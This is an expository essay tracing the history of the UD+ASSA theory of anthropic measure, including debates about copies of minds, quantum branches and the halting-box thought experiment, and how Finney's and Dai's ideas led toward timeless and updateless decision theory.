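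Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, arrived at the same theory independently in April 2011. After Dai pointed him to Finney's summary, he added a note to his post, *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, saying that his idea was exactly the one Dai had first articulated. He was glad that the theory makes a simulation's weight depend on its hardware. For example, a computer two atoms thick might be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If thickness didn't count, the split would suddenly double the measure of the mind the computer was running. Under the theory, the thick computer already counts twice as much as a thin one, so the mind's measure stays the same.

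Dai, who had by then abandoned the theory, asked whether Christiano would be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut the simulation down. The theory treats the two as equivalent, but few people would be indifferent between them.

There may be a way to avoid this. A commenter on Christiano's second post about the theory suggested that the interpretation program could find a computer once, early on, and then follow it through time. If the computer later got thinner, the program would need hardly any extra bits. If it split in two, the program would need one more bit to specify which half to follow. By the same logic, a program that finds your biological brain and follows you into the machine might need very few extra bits for an upload. Finney's warning is therefore less certain than it sounds, because which kind of program is shorter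 depends on the details.

The preference for things that are easy to locate also led Finney to the stranger conclusion, in 2008, that a detailed recording of a brain's activity could contribute vastly more measure than the brain did. A recording lasts for years, so the program that locates it can specify the time less precisely. He suggested that we might accept Bostrom's simulation argument with the proviso that the simulations are stored recordings.

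### What it predicts about physics

Finney ended his July 2005 list of the theory's problems with eight predictions. Apart from those about the number of observers, the main ones are that the laws of nature and the initial conditions fit into a relatively simple program, that the universe is not much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, and that no substantially simpler program produces observers nearly as easily as ours does.

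The words "nearly as easily" are important because the bits needed to find an observer also count. Suppose that some universe has laws 1,000 bits shorter than ours, but its observers are so rare that finding one takes 1,500 more bits. Its observers then get less measure from it than we get from our universe. To refute the theory, we would therefore have to find that minds are reasonably common in something like the Game of Life, not just possible. This makes the prediction harder to test, since we would need to estimate how often life arises under laws we have never seen at work.

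### Whose computer?

By 2005 Finney had adopted a theory that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, a weakness that had already worried him in 1999. Mallah had proposed deciding what a physical system computes by looking for the simplest mapping. Finney replied in July 1999 that you can construct a universal machine that makes any given string as simple or as complex as you like, an objection he called "probably fatal". In March he had thought that Dai's version handled the problem better, because a rigged machine would give the wrong answer only in a vanishingly small set of worlds.

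Nobody has found the one obvious machine that Finney hoped for. Dai (2007) wrote in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one would look like. When Dai raised the matter with Christiano in 2011, Christiano had no idea how to choose either, and saw no clear reason to expect a good argument for any choice.

This matters more when the margin is small. A machine that makes a sofa think like Einstein needs billions of bits of something like Einstein's thoughts built into it, and it seems fair to call that cheating. But the penalty for a tiny upload is only 20 bits or so, and two ordinary machines could easily give figures for a particular mind that differ by more than that. The theory's conclusion about crystals is therefore much safer than its conclusion about uploading.

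Finney noticed another problem while writing his July list. The universal distribution is uncomputable. You can approximate it by running more and more programs, but no procedure gives the exact value. If measure determines what we experience, we feel the effects of an uncomputable formula, so we are dealing with actual infinities. The day before, he had explained at length why that was impossible.

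### The aliens' black box

That explanation was a reply to a story in *is induction unformalizable?* by Dai (2005). In the story, aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every case. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can, and it never fails. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses UD+ASSA, which gives such boxes a probability of zero. The AI therefore concludes that the sample has been right every time by chance, and it forbids the sale.

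Moshe Looks, a colleague of the list member Ben Goertzel, asked whether the AI would at least consider the possibility that the box works for all programs up to some length $S$. Dai answered that it would, with a probability of about $2^{-S}$. The answers to all those cases contain as much information as $S$ bits of a number that no program can compress, so any program that generates them must be about $S$ bits long. A human would be convinced long before the box had answered correctly for every program up to length $S$, but even at that point the AI would give it only one chance in $2^{100}$ of working for programs 100 bits longer.

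Finney considered changing the theory but decided against it. He doubted that any finite set of observations could overturn beliefs so close to the foundations of mathematics, and concluded that the aliens must be cheating. He wrote that imagining a universe where their boxes were real was like imagining aliens who arrive with a formula that is both true and false.

That comparison goes too far. Turing's proof shows that no computer program can solve the halting problem, not that no physical object can, and Finney himself mentioned that point particles under Newton's laws of gravity could in theory be made to do it. His better argument was that allowing one such box leads to a series of ever more powerful ones, with no natural place to stop. Dai had tried to jump to the top of the series with a measure based on the length of an object's description in set theory. But that measure also gives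 zero weight to a conceivable device that can tell whether any statement of set theory is true.

The next day Finney listed the story first among the theory's difficulties. He wrote that it suggests we shouldn't make the universal distribution the foundation of the multiverse unless we are absolutely certain that halting boxes can't exist.

Dai came back to this in 2007, having learned from a textbook how small a part of mathematics is computable. Dai still thought UD+ASSA a useful stepping stone, but saw a danger that people would program it into an AI, which would then be stuck forever with the belief that nothing uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal, another list member, objected that even a simple system of formal arithmetic can understand that uncomputable things have to exist. This doesn't remove the danger, since an AI could prove theorems about halting boxes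 all day and still give zero probability to having one on its desk. (The first part of Dai's critique attacked the ASSA, using a decision problem about copies.)

### Too many worlds

Finney was most troubled by an objection from quantum mechanics, which he credited Dai with raising first. A many-worlds universe has a short program because it needs no random choices. But it splits at every quantum event, perhaps every picosecond, and the interpretation program must specify which branch the brain is in. Finney guessed that any one observer-moment occupies something like $1/2^{2^{100}}$ of such a universe. Specifying its location would then take about $2^{100}$ bits, or $10^{30}$, while writing out the moment from scratch might take $10^{10}$. The theory therefore implies that a many-worlds universe contributes essentially nothing to our experience.

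Going back to a single world doesn't help if its randomness is genuine, since by Finney's 1999 estimate the record of its random events would take far more than $10^{100}$ bits. He saw a few ways out in 2005:

- Perhaps most branches contain us after all, the same people on the same mailing list. He thought this might seem absurd but was not impossible.
- Perhaps the space of branches has some structure that makes observers much easier to find. He had only the barest speculations about how.
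- Perhaps many-worlds is false, and quantum events only look random because a short program, a pseudo-random number generator, determines them.

Finney found the last idea more attractive than the first, although he had earlier called such a generator an "ugly kludge". It would mean that a small seed number has fixed everything since the Big Bang, and that a theory of many universes had refuted the many-worlds interpretation. In 1999 he had rejected it because a single pseudo-random history would almost certainly not produce humans like us. In 2005 he answered that we are the lucky ones whom a short seed did produce. Nobody has found such a pattern in quantum data, though with a good generator it would be hard to detect.

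Christiano hoped that quantum mechanics would support the theory. Given a description of the whole universe's quantum state, he suggested, the number of ways to specify an observer-moment might be proportional to the squared amplitude of the part of the state that contains it. If so, in the 99%-to-1% spin measurement that Finney had discussed with Bostrom, specifying "down" would take about 6.6 bits and specifying "up" almost none, and the standard quantum probabilities would follow from program length. If the calculation failed, Christiano said, he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse.

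His second post, nine days later, made the weaker argument that we are as entitled to use Occam's razor to explain the quantum rule as to explain the rest of physics. Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, says that the many attempts to derive the rule from the standpoint of observers inside the quantum state are not really analytic proofs. Even a successful derivation would solve only half of Finney's problem, because it would give the right odds between branches but leave the address of any branch enormously long.

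### Does the shortest program contain a world?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assessed the theory in 2021. He was open to the universal distribution as a way of assigning probabilities, but doubted that it helps much with anthropic reasoning. He granted that it handles infinite universes, and cases where it isn't clear how to count observers, better than its rivals do. His main complaint was that we have almost no idea what it implies.

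Finney's results all assume that the shortest program for your experiences first builds a world and then extracts you from it. Carlsmith called this picture "world and claw". He thought it plausible, but saw little argument for it beyond the fact that writing out the experiences directly would take longer, and there may be many other ways to compress them. Even if the program does build a world, it might specify the world and your location with the same bits, and then you can't reason about $n$ and $m$ separately. A commenter on Christiano's first post had raised a similar doubt, asking whether all of quantum mechanics and general relativity is really implicit in the mind of Socrates, or of a cow. Christiano had argued in that post that the shortest way to describe your thoughts is to describe the universe and point to your brain, but he later told Carlsmith that he didn't endorse the picture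 in any straightforward sense.

Carlsmith also disliked the theory's implication that two people with exactly the same experiences can have very different measures because one is easier to locate. He called this "soul magnetism". *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives an everyday example. Of two people on Earth, one will have a slightly shorter address, and a difference of $k$ bits gives that person $2^k$ times the other's measure. Your own measure might change as you walk around a park.

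Carlsmith also wondered why he wasn't a quark, which is much easier to specify than a person. *Summary of UDASSA* addresses a similar question, whether you might be a table or the number 3, and Finney's answer relies on the same restricted comparison that might exclude animals.

The physicist Markus Müller has developed a related theory that does not start by assuming that a world exists. *Law without law* (2017) postulates only that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer will see next, and tries to recover physics from that. A later paper, *Algorithmic Idealism*, applies the approach to the simulation hypothesis. Müller's talk *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024) describes some of the puzzles that motivate the theory, including that of a universe so large that vast numbers of brains with false memories form in it by chance.

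Müller's question is closer to the relative side of the old everything-list dispute than to Finney's side. UD+ASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but doesn't connect one moment to the next, so it can't predict what you are about to experience. Dai raised this problem with Christiano in 2011. If someone copies you, and later copies the copy, the theory gives a measure for every moment of all three people, but it doesn't determine whether you should expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

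## Copies of a mind and how to choose when you may be one of them

Dai's question to Christiano assumes that each copy of a person counts separately. Finney denied this in 1998 but had accepted it by 2005.

### One consciousness or a hundred

The 1998 discussion was about quantum immortality, the idea that if many-worlds is true you will never experience your own death, because you always survive in some branch. Mallah rejected this, arguing that your total measure shrinks in line with your apparent chance of survival. He argued that this is just as bad as somebody killing 50 of 100 copies of you, which would give you a 50% chance of being killed.

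Finney replied on 16 November that if the copies are identical, you are still alive, because there was only ever one consciousness running in parallel on 100 brains. He argued for this with computers:

1. Run a conscious AI program on 100 computers in lock step and shut down 50. The AI feels nothing.
2. Now run wires between the computers, joining each point in every circuit to the same point in all the others. You have one computer with a lot of redundancy. Take away half of it, and again the AI feels nothing.
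3. If you think the two cases differ, replace the wires with variable resistances, so that you can go smoothly from one case to the other. It would be odd if the AI's consciousness split at some particular resistance.
4. If you think the AI loses something in both cases, consider one computer with wires and transistors of double width. Surely an AI wouldn't feel any different on a thinner one. But you can divide the wide wires lengthwise with a variable resistance, which brings back the earlier cases.

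Finney had tried a version of this in July, in a debate with Harvey Newstrom on the Extropians list. That version used a divider that could be switched between conducting and insulating, so an opponent could say that the mind splits when you flip the switch, a reply that the variable resistance rules out.

The argument makes it hard to believe in a sharp point at which one mind becomes two, but it doesn't follow that there is only one mind throughout. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, divides a computer in much the same way and comes to the opposite conclusion. He starts with a copper wire and an imaginary plane along its length, then puts insulation in the plane, then moves the two halves far apart. He thinks the mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because each half would then carry on computing by itself if something interfered with the other. He accepts that there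 can be a fractional number of minds if the insulation lets signals through at random.

Bostrom's main reason for counting identical experiences separately is moral. If they were a single experience, copying a brain in agony would do no harm. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain every possible brain state already, so nobody could ever cause any pain. We also couldn't learn from measurements in such a universe. Somewhere in it, people wrongly measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin instead of 2.7. We trust our reading because far more people get the right result than the wrong one, but that reason fails if identical experiences count as one.

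This exposes a weakness in Finney's test. The AI would feel no change when half the computers went off, but half of its experience might still have stopped. If two people are in identical pain and one recovers, the other feels no change either, yet there is less pain in total.

### How copies came to count

In January 1999 Finney still held that it doesn't matter how fast, how many times or in what medium a program runs. Dai objected that if everything exists, this view gives every conscious experience the same measure, which is possible only if there are finitely many experiences. Finney answered that measure could vary even if copies aren't counted, as it does for the branches of a quantum universe.

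He brought up the wired computers again in June 2002, after Lee Corbin, another Extropian, had welcomed signs that people were starting to care whether their lives ran once or twice. This time Finney concluded from the argument that a program has no well-defined number of runs, so it makes no sense to say that an extra run is good. Three days later he added that you can't tell one run from another. If you pause a program, run it again from the start to the same point, and then continue, nothing in the stored data determines which of the two runs you are continuing.

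But Finney also recalled Dai's answer to him years before, that size might count in the same way as number. He wished that everyone who valued extra runs would also value running on a bigger computer, since either way the program gets more of the universe's resources. On this view, as with Christiano's thick computer, the double-width machine counted as two from the beginning. Finney in 1998 had counted it as one throughout, and for Bostrom the number rises from one to two. By 2005 Finney was using the resource rule himself.

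In November 2002 he distinguished copies from quantum splits. He wrote that if you survive only when ten quantum coins all land heads, your chance is 1 in 1,024, which rules out quantum immortality. But if somebody starts 999 copies of a running program, lets them all diverge for a few minutes and then shuts down all but one, the program can expect to survive. He asked an opponent to imagine that someone secretly made 999 copies of him overnight and killed them a day later, and asked whether the opponent would have had only one chance in a thousand of surviving.

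By April 2005 Finney could put the difference in terms of measure. Suppose that a universe takes $n$ bits to specify. If it splits on a quantum coin toss, each branch takes $n+1$ bits and has half the weight, so your total measure stays the same:

$$2 \times 2^{-(n+1)} = 2^{-n}$$

If somebody copies you inside a universe that doesn't split, that universe keeps its full weight and now contains two of you, so your measure doubles. Mazer asked what it doubles relative to, since copying a whole planet would leave everyone's share unchanged. Finney replied that nobody is likely to copy a planet, and that even if someone did, the moments after the copying would have more measure than the moments before.

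The doubling of measure assumes that the interpretation program gives each copy's position in space directly. If the program instead follows you through time, it needs an extra bit to choose between the copies, so each copy gets half the original measure, as in a quantum split.

In June 2005 Finney argued that people would come to want copies whatever philosophers decided. Copying is like reproduction, he reasoned, so people who like it will end up with more of the universe's resources, and the habit will spread. He thought people in such a society would work as hard to make a copy as we do to avoid dying. They would even rather be copied and have one of the two copies tortured than face a small chance of torture without being copied. Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, replied that people in rich countries use birth control, that nobody is marching for the right to clone themselves,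 and that what evolution favours isn't necessarily what we ought to want.

### Destroyed in Brussels

In the same post Finney said there was "no 'fact of the matter'" about what being copied is like, only what each person remembers at each moment. He still tried to work out what a traveller should expect. On 20 June he imagined a teleporter that sends you to both Washington and Moscow. After an hour, the Moscow copy moves to a computer that runs it ten times over. He asked whether you should expect a 50% chance of experiencing the first hour in Moscow, but about a 90% chance of experiencing what happens there afterwards. He wasn't sure, because he was sceptical about continuity of identity. If both figures described one continuing person, some people who woke up in Washington would have to find themselves in Moscow an hour later.

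After he named UD+ASSA in July 2005, Finney analysed a similar case from Marchal, in which a machine destroys you in Brussels and builds copies in Washington and Moscow. This time he compared whole lives instead of observer-moments. For each possible life, he asked how long a program must be to produce a record of that life when given the universe as input.

He first considered an ordinary death. A program that records a life of 90 years can follow the brain until it stops working. A program that records only the first 50 years of that life needs extra bits for an instruction to stop there. The full life therefore has more measure than the shortened one.

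Finney then applied this to the teleporter. The life that ends in Brussels has a short program, because the program only has to follow your brain until the machine destroys it. To record a life that continues in Moscow, the program must also find the new brain. It could store the distance and direction, but specifying a position a couple of thousand kilometres away to within a few nanometres takes roughly 150 bits. Finney thought that following the signal that carries your description between the cities would take fewer bits, though it still needs extra code. The Washington and Moscow programs are about equally long, and both are longer than the Brussels one, so he concluded that, informally speaking, you will most likely die in Brussels.

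Finney's weakest step is the switch from moments to lives, because the same principles don't apply to both, although he remarked that they do. Every moment in the life that ends in Brussels also belongs to the lives that continue, so the extra measure of the life that ends can't belong to any experience of dying. And if you weigh moments singly, a program can find the brain in Moscow by its own address, without following anything from Belgium, so waking up there has about as much measure as stepping into the machine. It's also doubtful that the simplest program would lose track of you, but nobody knows enough about such programs to say.

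### The game with a TV and a stereo

In June 2002, Dai attacked the self-sampling assumption on both lists, complaining that it leaves no room for wanting your copies to have a variety of experiences. Finney thought that the values of separate copies must simply add up. He argued that the 20th apple is worth less to you than the first because you are sick of apples by then, but if you are choosing for 20 separate universes, you do best to eat your favourite fruit in every one. Dai answered that knowing what happens to the other copies can change what you value here. On 27 June, Dai withdrew the attack for a different reason and promised to explain it.

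Finney was reading *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* by the philosopher James Joyce, which Dai had recommended. On 12 July he wrote that he hadn't known what decision theory was, and that it had sounded trivial because you would just pick the best outcome. The split over Newcomb's problem surprised him. In this problem, a very reliable predictor puts a small sum in one box, and puts a large sum in a second box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Evidential decision theory favours taking just the second box, because that choice is good evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theory, which Joyce defends, favours taking both, because your choice can't change what the boxes already contain. Finney had always been "a take-one-box guy" but admitted that Joyce made a pretty good case. He wondered whether the theory could also tell people how to choose when they are about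 to be copied.

Three days later, Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, gave the promised explanation. Two copies of a person S, called A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. Their choices win prizes for S:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's choice | TV | worse TV |
| B's choice | stereo | TV |

S likes the better TV most and the stereo least, but would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. Suppose the better TV is worth 10 to S, the worse TV 8 and the stereo 6. If you reason as a random copy and look only at your own prize, option 1 is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and option 2 is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9. So you and your copy both choose option 2, and S ends up with two TVs.

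Dai's diagnosis was that this leaves out game theory. If you expect the other copy to choose option 1, you should choose it too, because any other choice gives S either two TVs or the worse TV with the stereo. Both choosing option 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone. (The post has "option 2" in two places where the argument needs option 1.)

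You could get the same answer by thinking of yourself as both copies at once, as Dai had proposed in June. Dai now rejected this because of a prisoner's dilemma with amnesia, in which neither player remembers which one they are. If both players cooperate, each gets one year in prison, and if both defect, each gets five. If only one defects, that player gets three months and the other gets ten years. Thinking of yourself as both would lead you to cooperate, which Dai found counterintuitive because defecting gets you less time whatever the other player does.

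### Finney's mirror

On 16 July, Finney first asked what the amnesia added when the payoffs were the same for both players. He also asked whether someone who knows they are about to be copied, and that the copies will play this game, should firmly decide beforehand to cooperate.

The next day he argued that Nash equilibrium doesn't apply to exact copies. If both players run the same deterministic program, including the part that generates their "random" numbers, the other player has "no more freedom to behave differently than does an image ...". Only two of the four outcomes in the table can happen, and the better one is that both cooperate.

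Finney applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs your program until you choose, rewinds it, fills the boxes to match your choice and runs it again. While you are choosing, you can't tell which run you are in. In the earlier run your choice causes the money to be there, so there is a 50% chance that taking one box has that effect. He thought this might be enough to justify taking one box even under causal decision theory. The argument works only if, during the earlier run, you care how much money you get in the later one.

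Parts of this had appeared before. Finney had mentioned Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that people who reason alike should cooperate because they will make the same choice. Leslie (1991) had imagined an exact double who moves whenever he does. He held that his own running doesn't genuinely cause the double to run, though in a weaker sense the double may run "because" he does. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues about Newcomb's problem, much as Finney does, that anyone who can predict you reliably must be running a copy of you, and that you could be the copy.

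The idea became important when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, developed timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky (2009) says in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that you should choose as though you control the output of the abstract computation you carry out. Finney's two players are the simplest case, since they carry out the same computation in full. The later theory also covers agents who share only their way of deciding. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* distinguishes you from your decision algorithm, which is much smaller than you are and runs in many more places.

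The *Timeline of decision theory* quotes a later comment in which Dai said Finney's post came "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT". Dai also recalled agreeing with Finney in 2002, though neither took the idea further. Dai had forgotten the post until rediscovering it, but guessed that it must have had some influence once Yudkowsky started talking about similar ideas.

### The die game

In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (September 2007) used another game with copies to explain the move away from the theory. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer. He throws a ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9 and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. You then have to guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, he will support your family. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

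Every result occurs in some world. The nine worlds without a 0 contain one copy of you each, and the world with a 0 contains 91, so under the ASSA you should be 91% sure that you are in the "0" world. Dai would still guess "not 0", because that supports the family in nine worlds instead of one, and what matters is the measure of the outcomes you care about rather than your own measure.

One of Finney's two objections was that the game would be better with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and copies made only on tails, because the two kinds of reasoning would then recommend different answers. Dai replied that they already do, since "0 or not 0" amounts to a coin with a 90% bias.

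In his other, better objection, Finney supposed that the copies lead separate lives for a few days before they answer. Almost everyone would then agree that you are probably one of the 91, but you would still guess "not 0" for your family's sake. So "not 0" can be the right guess even if the 91% is correct. Dai had made the copies identical only so that they couldn't disagree. He replied that if we end up ignoring the probability, we may as well do without it.

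Both points hold. You can keep the 91% and still make the better guess if you remember that 91 copies share the credit for one payment. Guessing "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01, and guessing "not 0" is worth 0.09, which is again nine times as much. Dai's method gives the same answer without this extra step. But as Papaioannou pointed out, the answer would change if each copy that guessed correctly got a treat, because 91 copies would get one for guessing "0" and only nine for guessing "not 0".

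Finney had found the same gap between belief and betting ten years earlier. In September 1997 he considered an experiment that clones you whenever a coin lands heads. If there are 64 parallel runs, one for each possible sequence of six tosses, they end with 729 people, who on average have seen heads two thirds of the time. But if you therefore bet $200 against $100 on heads, you lose on average, because the two people who see heads have to split the winnings. Finney concluded that you should bet as if the chance were one half, regardless of how often you will subjectively see heads. Two days later he added that two people can earn twice as much as one and bear twice the debt, so it may be rational to accept a bet on which the other side expects to profit.

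### Updateless decision theory

On 29 March 2006, before writing up the die game, Dai had sent the everything-list what he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". He posted the full proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), on 13 August 2009 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started that February.

It asks you to imagine you are an AI that knows its own source code, $S$, and has an input, $X$, containing all its memories and sensory data. You have to return an output, $Y$. You consider every program that might describe the world and find the places where it runs $S$ on $X$. Then you work out how those programs would run for each possible $Y$, and return the $Y$ with the best expected result.

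You never have to decide which copy you are. In the die game, ten world-programs run $S$ on the same input, and "not 0" gives a good result in nine of them. It makes no difference that one of the ten runs $S$ 91 times. This approach also accounts for Finney's mirror, because two exact copies with the same input are two calls to the same program.

The theory is called updateless because it doesn't discard the worlds that your evidence rules out. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. A program that follows UDT pays on heads because that policy gains $4,950 on average, even though paying looks like a pure loss once you have seen heads.

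Dai suggested Tegmark's multiverse of all mathematical structures as the default setting. The everything-list had long discussed this multiverse, but Dai's proposal uses measure differently. The weights on the possible worlds help to represent what the AI cares about, and nobody has to work out the chance of being a particular observer. Dai left two large problems open: how to reason about mathematical facts you haven't yet worked out, and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

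The post credits ideas from the forum and some of Dai's own, and does not name Finney. Finney had explained and defended the theory that Dai was moving away from, and in 2002 he had asked about deciding before the copying and had given the mirror argument. Apart from Dai's guess about the mirror argument, little connects Finney with the making of UDT, so his part in it was probably indirect. His part in thinking about AI risk was probably indirect too. He used AI programs in these discussions because they are easy to pause and copy, and the 2007 warning about building UD+ASSA into an AI came from Dai.

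UDT doesn't settle whether Finney was right in 1998 or in 2005. If the copies themselves enjoy or suffer the results, the AI's preferences must already specify how much better 91 identical pleasures are than one. Dai still treats the foundations as unfinished. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025) collects problems in AI risk, many of them philosophical, that too few people understand, and links back to the 2009 post.
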